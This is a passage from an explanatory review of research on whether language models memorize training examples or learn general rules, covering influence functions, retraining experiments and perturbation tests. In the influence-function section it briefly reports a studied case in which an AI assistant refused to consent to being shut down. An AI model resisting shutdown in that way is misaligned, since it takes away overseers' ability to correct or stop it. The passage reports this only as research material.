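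This rule is short but hard to learn through gradual training, because a learner that has found nine of the ten positions still does no better than chance and so gets no reward for getting closer. The share of possible cases in the training set can also matter. On a task based on a cellular automaton, the same network scored 99.9 percent on new strings of 20 digits and 50.3 percent on strings of 25. It had trained on nearly a tenth of the roughly one million possible 20-digit strings, but only about 0.3 percent of the 25-digit strings. The network with the dials had trained on 30 percent of all cases.

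A search over programs did far better. Singhal and colleagues showed 100 labeled examples to GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model that could also run code, and had it propose up to five Python programs. They ran each program on another 100 examples and kept the best one. The chosen programs were perfect on 10 of the 13 tasks, including the one with ten hidden positions and one that involves deciding whether a 100-digit number is prime. When GPT-5-Thinking labeled new cases directly, using all 200 examples and the same tools, it scored only 79 percent on the hidden-positions task and 62 percent on the prime-number task.

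The search works only if the model proposes the right kind of program, which seems easier when the rule is familiar. When the task was to decide whether the number *plus 47* was prime, accuracy fell from 100 to 80.6 percent, although the program needs only one extra addition. On labels made with SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random, the method did no better than chance. Still, 200 examples can be enough to identify a rule that ordinary training misses with 100,000. A network's perfect score on its training data is therefore no evidence that it has found the rule, even when the rule is short.

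### From one task to another

A mechanism found in one task is evidence about another only if the network uses the same parts for both. Nanda and colleagues found similar dials in networks with more layers and with other prime numbers in place of 113, but they warned that their measures were specific to small networks and one task. Even within arithmetic, the overlap can be limited. In Llama 3 8B, about 45 percent of the neurons important for each of the four basic operations were not important for any of the other three.

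Parts of a network can also serve several purposes. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers, worked out its method and copied its weights into a larger model. After further training, mostly on subtraction, the larger model used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise used the same entry of its addition table for sums and for citations. Swapping the entry changed the answer in the citation task, which is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than success on both tasks would be.

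These methods are harder to apply to the behavior that matters most for safety, such as honesty. Nanda and colleagues could write down a procedure for addition and check every step. Nobody can write down a similar procedure for honesty, so researchers would not know exactly what to look for or when they had found all of it.

Simpler safety rules are more promising, and findings from arithmetic can at least suggest where to test them. An assistant that sends refund requests above $100 to a supervisor has to compare two numbers. If it compared them using only a rough sense of size, like the first of Claude's two paths, it would handle a request for $5,000 correctly but might let one for $103 through. Nobody has shown that assistants compare amounts this way, but a company could check by testing many requests just above and below the limit.

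## Tracing answers to training documents

Looking inside a network can show how it computes an answer, but not which training documents the answer depends on. If the model retrieves stored examples, its answer should depend heavily on a few documents, probably ones that contain the answer. If it applies a general procedure, its answer should depend slightly on many documents, most of which have only the procedure in common with the question.

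The direct way to test whether a document influenced a model's answer is to delete the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document in a large training set would be too expensive. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s that researchers applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

### Estimating the effect of one document

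The estimate combines three quantities. The gradient of the answer is a list of how much the answer's probability would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient of the document is a similar list for the model's loss (prediction error) on that document. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the weights in place, and one more document moves them little. Where it is nearly flat, one document can move them further. The formula therefore multiplies by the inverse of the Hessian:

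influence of document z on answer f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇ for a gradient, H for the Hessian and L for the loss. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by its only weight, a rate per mile. It learns from ten trips, and the rate that fits them best is $2 a mile. One of the trips was 3 miles long and cost $9, but the model predicts $6 for it. How much does that trip affect the $10 prediction for a 5-mile ride?

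The gradient of the answer is 5, because each extra dollar in the rate adds $5 to the fare. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of the trip is its error times its distance, (6 − 9) × 3, or −9. The Hessian is the average squared distance of the ten trips, say 10. The influence is −5 × (1/10) × (−9), or 4.5. Each trip is a tenth of the original data, so the formula predicts that adding a second copy of this one would raise the fare by a tenth of 4.5, or $0.45. Retraining with the copy actually raises it by $0.41, and retraining without the trip lowers it by $0.49.

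Language models require much rougher approximations, because the Hessian for a model with 52 billion weights would have more than 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the Hessian one layer at a time, left out the attention layers and searched only a sample of the training data.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a unique lowest point of the loss, which is not true of large networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated instead how the answer would change if an added document could move the weights only a short way from where training left them. They expect this estimate to miss some effects of training, such as the formation of complex circuits. A document that helped build something like the addition dials early in training might get a low score.

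### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. For each answer, they scored millions of 512-token training passages. A score of 1 means adding another copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted for the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A few passages with such low scores could not account for answers this improbable.

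Influence was still unevenly spread. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But the search covered millions of passages, so the top 1 percent contains tens of thousands, which is far from an answer copied out of one document.

The kind of passage that was influential changed with the size of the model. For a question about how many clips Natalia sold in two months, a highly influential passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about whether the clips in an elevator accident were safety devices. For the largest model, one of the top passages added up the number of friends each of four girls had. In another case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The smallest model's top 20 passages shared short phrases with the refusal, such as "continue existing,"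 but had little to do with its meaning. The largest model's top 20 included a scene from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal talks with its crew before they leave it behind.

The smaller model's influential passages resembled the question in wording, while the larger model's resembled it in theme. Both are forms of similarity, so the larger model's more abstract influences do not by themselves show that it follows rules.

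Grosse and colleagues also checked that the method could detect memorization. When the model completed famous quotations, such as the Gettysburg Address, the top passages contained the same text. Apart from such cases, they found no clear example of an assistant's answer copying a whole sentence.

In one test, a passage's influence depended surprisingly heavily on word order. The test used the answer "Zorald Pfaff" to a question about the first president of the invented Republic of Astrobia, and compared passages that stated this fact in different ways. Passages that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence. Passages that put the name first had no more influence than passages that gave the name without the office. This fits a finding by Lampinen and colleagues, whose model could not name celebrities from their descriptions after fine-tuning only on text in which the name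 came before the description.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the method to compare how models recall facts with how they do mathematics. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. For each question, they ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence.

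They then looked for the answer in the top 500 documents. For mathematical questions, they also counted separate documents that each contained one step of the solution.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found steps of the solution in sampled documents that ranked below the top 500.

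The top documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve the problem instead. Documents that gave the method for calculating a slope, in code or as a formula, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were laid out.

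This is good evidence that the models did not simply look up their answers. It is weaker evidence that they applied a rule, because many of the influential documents contained similar calculations with other numbers, and a model could solve a new problem by adapting memorized examples of the procedure.

Ruis and colleagues also note that the models might depend on rare documents outside the study's sample, which was a small part of the training data. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and it would be odd for a model to need rare documents to multiply small numbers.

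It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the model memorized a fact even though no single document had much influence. A fact such as "7 × 3 = 21" appears in so many documents that deleting any one of them would hardly matter. This objection is weaker for slope questions, which gave the clearest results, because their particular numbers are less likely to recur.

### Do influential documents contain what they should?

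Both studies judged whether documents were relevant after the method had selected them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, instead decided in advance which sentences should matter. They trained small models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then took test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right and checked whether three influence methods identified them as the sentences responsible.

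The methods did so on average, but their success varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars" rather than "There are all cars," up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself," the best figure was 30 percent, while a simple keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, no method exceeded 35 percent.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself." The results for facts are less clear. When one of the better methods was applied to a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. Another 66 percent mentioned one part, and some of these were little more than a name and a date, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high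 rank of these fragments to a scaling step that gives each mention more weight in a very short sentence.

Some of the one-part sentences may not have been mistakes. On facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times, removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The model may have learned some facts from indirect associations, such as a tendency to give common answers. The filter may also have missed sentences that used other names.

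These models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each with only one random seed, although the effect of removing a document can depend on chance events in training. Another comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), warns that relying on one kind of attribution method may give an incomplete view. Anyone looking for the fine-tuning data behind a harmful behavior should therefore remove the suspected documents and retrain the model before concluding that they caused it.

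### Near-duplicates and the meaning of memorization

Repeated text is a problem even for exact retraining. If a training set contains five nearly identical documents and one is removed, the model can still learn the same thing from the other four. Each document then appears unimportant, even though the model may have learned the text very well.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were 100 questions in five versions each, with answers that differed by a token or two. They compared models trained on a record with models not trained on it to measure its self-influence, which is how much training on the record reduces the model's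 loss on it.

Self-influence averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers much more closely, scoring 0.36 on a 0-to-1 measure of text overlap, compared with 0.07 for unique answers. A researcher who looked only at self-influence would have concluded that the models had memorized the near-duplicated answers less.

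The full set of influences revealed the duplicates. The most influential record had about nine times the influence of the next for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for one with near-duplicates. A search for influential documents in a very large corpus may miss some relevant copies, though. Training texts can also overlap only partly. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory," in which a model pieces a passage together from several such texts.

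The disagreement between the two scores arises partly because "memorized" has several meanings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compare three:

- **Recollection:** the model can reproduce the text, or predicts it with a loss below some fixed threshold.
- **Counterfactual memorization:** the model predicts the text better than it would at the same point in training without having seen it. Self-influence measures this.
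- **Contextual memorization:** the model predicts the text better than it ever would have without having seen it, however long it trained on everything else.

Reproducing a training document can be misleading evidence of memorization, because a model that counts from 1 to 1,000 may match a document exactly without having needed it. Similarly, a German speaker and an English speaker might both recite a German paragraph, but the German speaker would rely less on rote memory, because knowing the language makes many of the words predictable.

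Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on strings from an artificial language and tracked when it memorized three strings that differed in frequency. By the recollection measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The other two measures gave the reverse order. The frequent string shared more of its structure with other strings, so the model could predict it fairly well without having seen it and had to predict it even better to count as having memorized it under those measures.

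### Is every trained network an exemplar model?

Kernel machines add up weighted similarities to training examples, much as the generalized context model (GCM) does. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that neural networks are approximately kernel machines too. For a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method, Domingos proved that the output y for a new input x can be written as

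y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and b is the output before training. K measures similarity by comparing gradients. If the same small changes to the weights would move the outputs for x and xᵢ in the same direction, the two inputs are similar at that moment, and K adds up this similarity over the whole course of training. The coefficient aᵢ reflects how much the loss depended on the output for that example.

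Each example contributes separately to every change in the weights, so the resulting change in any output is also a sum of contributions from the examples. The proof adds up all these output changes to get the formula, which is exact only if the steps are infinitely small. Domingos left open whether the formula extends to the more elaborate versions of gradient descent.

Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a "superposition" of its training examples, and that using the network amounts to matching a new input against all of them at once. If he is right, Hahn and Chater were wrong to say that such networks have no past inputs to match new ones against.

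But this is a much looser sense of matching than the one in exemplar theory. In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are fixed once training ends, but here, as Domingos acknowledges, they change with each new input. The similarity measure also depends on the path the weights took during training, and therefore on all the training data. Inputs that look nothing alike can count as similar if the network has come to treat them alike.

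A network with a single weight shows how much this can differ from comparing an input with stored examples. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, which starts at 0, and is trained to output 2 for the input 1 and 4 for the input 2. Gradient descent brings w to 2, so the network doubles any number. For the input 10, the formula attributes 4 of the output to the first example and 16 to the second. For the input 100, it attributes 40 and 160. The contributions grow as the input gets farther from the examples, whereas similarity in the GCM shrinks with distance.

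The formula also applies to networks that generalize in different ways. In Barron and White's experiment, the smallest network answered the withheld sums correctly and three larger ones failed. The theorem covers all four networks to the same extent, so it can't be used to determine which of them depended on memorized sums. It is a mathematical version of the mimicry argument, which holds that a suitable choice of similarity can reproduce any rule.

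The theorem establishes that we can divide a network's output into contributions its examples made during training. This helps explain why influence methods compare gradients. Of the three methods Sindlinger and colleagues tested, the simplest compares them only at the end of training, and it was the least accurate. But knowing what each example contributed during training doesn't show that the finished network retrieves those examples when it answers.

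### Why rare cases may require memorization

A learner sometimes cannot do well without memorizing. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines an example's label as memorized if the learner gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have otherwise. This definition applies counterfactual memorization to categories.

The argument starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail, a large number of types that are each rare. Suppose a tenth of all cases belong to 1,000 rare types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a learner sees 10,000 examples. On average, about 368 of the rare types will appear exactly once, and together these will make up about 3.7 percent of future cases. If nothing else in the data predicts their labels, a learner that ignores one-off examples will have to guess on all of them, however well it has learned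 the common patterns.

The learner cannot memorize only the useful examples because, as the review *SoK* (2023) explains, a mislabeled example and the only example of a rare type look the same statistically during training. In the refund assistant's records, a single case in which a clerk sent a small request to a supervisor might reflect a real exception, such as a customer who had died, or a clerk's mistake. An assistant that memorizes the case will handle the next such customer correctly if the exception was real, and will repeat the clerk's mistake otherwise.

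The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later research supports the theory in both image and language tasks. It adds that memorization can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that some theoretical results may not carry over to typical datasets. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar to the theory in language models. At the point in training when their models predicted new strings best, the models had already memorized some training strings by both the counterfactual and the contextual measure.

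A memorized example may also help a model with inputs that are not near copies of it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can use rare features it has memorized to handle new combinations of them. Evidence that a model memorized an example therefore doesn't show that it can use the example only in similar cases.

### Removing a construction and retraining

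Deleting one training document has little effect if others contain the same pattern, so some researchers remove every instance of the pattern and train a new model on the remaining data. If the new model still handles the pattern, it cannot be retrieving stored instances of it.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days," which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on a modest amount of text learned the construction even when the text contained no examples of it. They relied on related constructions. (English has several, such as "a few days," in which "a" also comes before a plural noun.)

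*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) extends the method to a wide range of constructions. Accuracy generally fell only a little after the removal, which shows that the models did not depend only on memorized instances. A developer who deleted every document about a dangerous ability could likewise fail to remove it, since related documents might be enough to teach it.

Other results give less support to the idea that models generalize. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba and colleagues (2024) added sentences with invented words to the training data instead of removing sentences. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the models learned how to use an invented word from direct evidence, such as a sentence with the word as the subject of "loves herself," but not from less direct evidence.

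Sindlinger and colleagues' own removals also lowered accuracy more. In their largest model, accuracy on words like "anymore," which normally need a negative such as "not," fell from 86 to 54 percent, where guessing would score 50. With larger training sets, accuracy on three of their four patterns fell to about chance or below. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that earlier models may have stayed above chance because of word combinations left in the training data. Some of the earlier filters were indeed narrow. Those for plurals and passives, for example, removed a construction only when it contained words from the test.

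Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, combined removal with influence functions to find out what models learn from when direct examples are missing. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the sentences that contained it and identified the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the training text. They then retrained the models without those 60,000 sentences. For every pattern and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

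The influential sentences met some of the pattern's structural conditions 4.7 times as often as the random sentences did, but their wording was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen for their similar wording did less harm. The models had therefore learned from something more abstract than matching words, which could be either a rule or similarity between structures.

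The damage was also fairly local. Removing the sentences that supported one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Patterns of the same broad grammatical type lost an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for unrelated ones. The experiment resembles Hahn and Chater's test of local and global errors, but a separate rule for each pattern would produce the same result. To distinguish stored examples from rules, researchers would have to check whether the errors within a pattern fell mostly on the sentences most similar to the ones they removed.

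## Familiar problems with changed details

People who don't control a model's training can't delete text and retrain it, but they can test the finished model by changing the question. In a perturbation test, researchers take problems that were probably in the training data, change a detail in each, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. They may change the names and numbers in a word problem, which leaves the solution method the same, or change a rule so that the right answer is different.

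Someone who knows the method should do about as well on the changed problem as on the original, but a model that depends on stored cases should do worse, either because the changed problem resembles those cases less or because the most similar case has a different answer.

Accuracy can also fall because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, or because the model misreads the changed part or interprets it as it would usually be meant in similar problems. The model's answers may also be unstable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions in 32 setups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples in the prompt. A model's answers in one setup were a poor guide to which questions it found hard, with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over all 32 setups raised reliability to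 at least 0.85 for every model that beat guessing. One wrong answer to one changed question is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need to test many changed versions.

### Sums in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a basic assumption of each. One task was adding two-digit numbers, which they changed from base 10 to other bases. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. The sum 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two left over. The procedure of adding each column and carrying is the same in both bases.

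Wu and colleagues also asked the models for the number that comes after a given one, to check whether they understood the instruction. The table shows results in percent for GPT-4, the best of the four models tested. For the sums, the researchers prompted it to work step by step.

| Base | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98 |
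| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100 |

Familiarity fits the pattern better than harder arithmetic does, because programmers use bases 8 and 16 and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Sums are slightly longer on average in base 9 than in base 10, and longer still in base 8, yet GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9. Misreading explains little of the drop, since GPT-4 could usually count in the new base.

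However, a model can depend on familiar conditions without storing any particular sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku's table of last digits would give 1 as the last digit when adding numbers that end in 5 and 6, which is right in base 10 but wrong in base 9. The test therefore measures how general a model's procedure is, and a model that uses a narrow rule can fail it as badly as one that uses stored examples.

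Sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers in base 9, though they could supply very few of the answers to the more than 5,000 possible sums. This is evidence that GPT-4 had something more general than stored answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. They also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the changed ones.

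Accuracy dropped similarly on the other tasks. GPT-4 solved 82.5 percent of a set of programming problems in Python, but 40.5 percent in an invented version that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8 to 82.7 percent when the premises contradicted common sense. Some changes make a task harder for anyone. Many musicians, if asked for a note of a familiar melody in an unusual key, would recall the note in the usual key and then convert it.

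### Common and uncommon ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. It suits this question because, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) explains, an easy shift can be much rarer on the internet than a harder one. A shift of 13 is common because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 2 takes fewer steps through the alphabet but appears much less often.

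*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was significantly better at the shift of 13 than at the other shift, both in decoding and in encoding messages. The difference remained after controlling for the length of each message and the probability of its text. A general rule for shifting letters would not favor 13.

Accuracy also depends on how probable the answer is. OpenAI's o1 was an early "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1 decoded 92 percent of messages correctly when the hidden text was of the most probable kind, but 47 percent when it was of the least probable kind. It also wrote more tokens of reasoning for improbable messages. The same effect appeared in three other tasks, including reversing a list of words.

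Another possible explanation, besides retrieval of whole stored messages, is that the model applies the right rule imperfectly and fills the gaps with what it expects to read, as people do with bad handwriting. Suppose its decoding makes the right sentence 10 times as likely as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. Combining the two makes the wrong sentence 10 times as likely as the right one. This is a sensible way to read handwriting, but it leads to errors when the message really is improbable.

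### New numbers in school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the test to GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that may have leaked into training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 25 models tested.

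| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Their results from changing the names and numbers in math problems are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's rose. Most of the smaller models did worse, and changing numbers hurt them more than changing names, which could mean they had seen the original problems. Harder arithmetic probably didn't cause the lower scores, since the two models the researchers checked could add numbers of up to four digits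 almost perfectly.

Researchers also disagree about whether the drops are larger than chance would produce. The original score rests on only 100 problems. If we treat these as a random sample, a score of 96 percent has a margin of error of almost 4 points, which is more than o1-preview's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that ignores this uncertainty and found significant drops for nearly all the models they plotted. They accept that the results would not be significant under the test their critics prefer.

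The irrelevant remark hurt performance far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview took 10 percent off a bill because prices had been 10 percent lower the year before.

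Models might make this mistake because they treat every number in a school problem as relevant, which is usually correct. Some of the remarks were also confusing. One problem was to find how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reasonable person might leave out the donated food.

But that doesn't account for everything. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight solved problems in which the remark made no difference to the answer. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. These models seem to have had a firm habit of turning every number into an operation. That habit is closer to a rule than to a stored example, though the rule is wrong, because the models applied it to problems about kiwis, prices and bread alike.

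### Memorizing puzzles and learning to solve them

In these experiments, nobody outside the companies knew which problems the models had seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this problem: they generated their own puzzles and fine-tuned models on them. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which.

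In a puzzle where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, Ann says "Bob is a knave," and Bob says "We are both knights." Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave, because if Ann were lying, Bob would be a knight making a false statement. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave," Ann must be a knave and Bob a knight, because if Ann were telling the truth, Bob would be a knave making a true statement. The two puzzles look almost the same, but someone who memorized the first answer and repeated it for the second would get both people wrong.

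Xie and colleagues define a memorization score as the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a small change:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

An unreliable model can get a positive score without memorizing anything. If it has a 50 percent chance of solving each version of a puzzle, it will solve the original and fail the changed one a quarter of the time, for a score of 0.25. That is the highest score unreliability alone can produce if the two versions are equally hard. After fine-tuning on puzzles with eight people, models scored around 0.5 on the training puzzles and generally lower on new ones, which is good evidence that they had memorized many answers.

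The models also learned to solve puzzles. Fine-tuning on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people, which the model could not have memorized. GPT-4o-mini solved almost none of the eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles.

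During the training of Llama 3 8B, the memorization score rose while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after a change fell. Both can happen because the score measures those failures as a share of all puzzles rather than of the solved ones. Suppose a model at first solves 20 of 100 puzzles and fails 16 of those after the change. Its memorization score is 0.16, and it fails 80 percent of the puzzles it had solved. Later it solves 95 and fails 50 of those after the change, so its score rises to 0.50 while the share falls to 53 percent. The model has memorized more puzzles and has also become better at solving them.

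Results from training on wrong answers support this conclusion. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on puzzles in which every answer misidentified at least one person, and it still became better at solving new puzzles. Most of the wrong answers identified some people correctly, which may have been enough to learn from. GPT-4o-mini improved when at most half the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

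Reversing the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, was much harder for the models than the other changes, and they got almost everything wrong. They had never seen puzzles with the roles reversed, so they could not have been recalling particular ones. They seem to have learned a general method that included the rule that knights tell the truth, and to have applied it even when the roles were explicitly reversed.

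The memorization score counts any failure, so it doesn't distinguish a model that repeats the old answer from one that makes a new mistake. Repeating the old answer is much stronger evidence of retrieval, especially in an eight-person puzzle with 256 possible answers.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most of these models are now two or three years old. Current models are far stronger but still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new questions in groups of four close variants, and kept a group's starting question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

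The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best scored 92.4 percent.

Although this resembles the drop in a perturbation test, much of it could come from counting several answers together, even if no variant is harder than any other. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and makes independent mistakes will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89 percent, of the time. Stored answers are an unlikely cause, since the questions were new.

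Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model may be able to count and still give the wrong number of mugs because it misperceived the picture. Such an error means the rule got the wrong input, so it is weak evidence about whether the model has the rule.

### Games without instructions

Researchers can also test generalization with problems that don't closely resemble any existing ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes interactive environments that resemble simple video games. The player receives no rules or stated goal and has to discover both by acting.

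When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1 percent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard test setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent in an adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November 2026 scores for the standard setup in two posts from that month, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" and "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka."

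| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The same model scored 37 points higher in September with a different setup. A low score in the standard setup is therefore poor evidence that a model can't work out the rules of a new environment. The model may have worked out the rules, and the setup may have made them hard to use.

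Astra's notes are more informative than its score. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces posts in which ARC Prize describes how the model wrote down a compact symbolic description of an environment, including the state of its parts and which control performed which operation. This description is much closer to a set of rules than to a collection of remembered games. Hahn and Chater count behavior as rule-based only if knowledge of the rule helps cause it. Researchers could test this by changing a line in the notes and checking whether the model's next moves change to match. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, calls the ability impressive but says that nobody knows how robust it is.

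These environments also became more familiar over time. According to the launch paper, earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable to overfitting as developers collected training data aimed at them. By September, developers had known the general style of the new environments for months, so a model could have learned useful habits for such games, although it would still have had to discover each game's rules.

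### A proof that did not exist

Proofs of open problems are the clearest evidence against retrieval of whole answers. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for many years, concerns how much of its input a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question. It implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider reported in "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (November 2026) that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof early that month, on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof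 and understood it.

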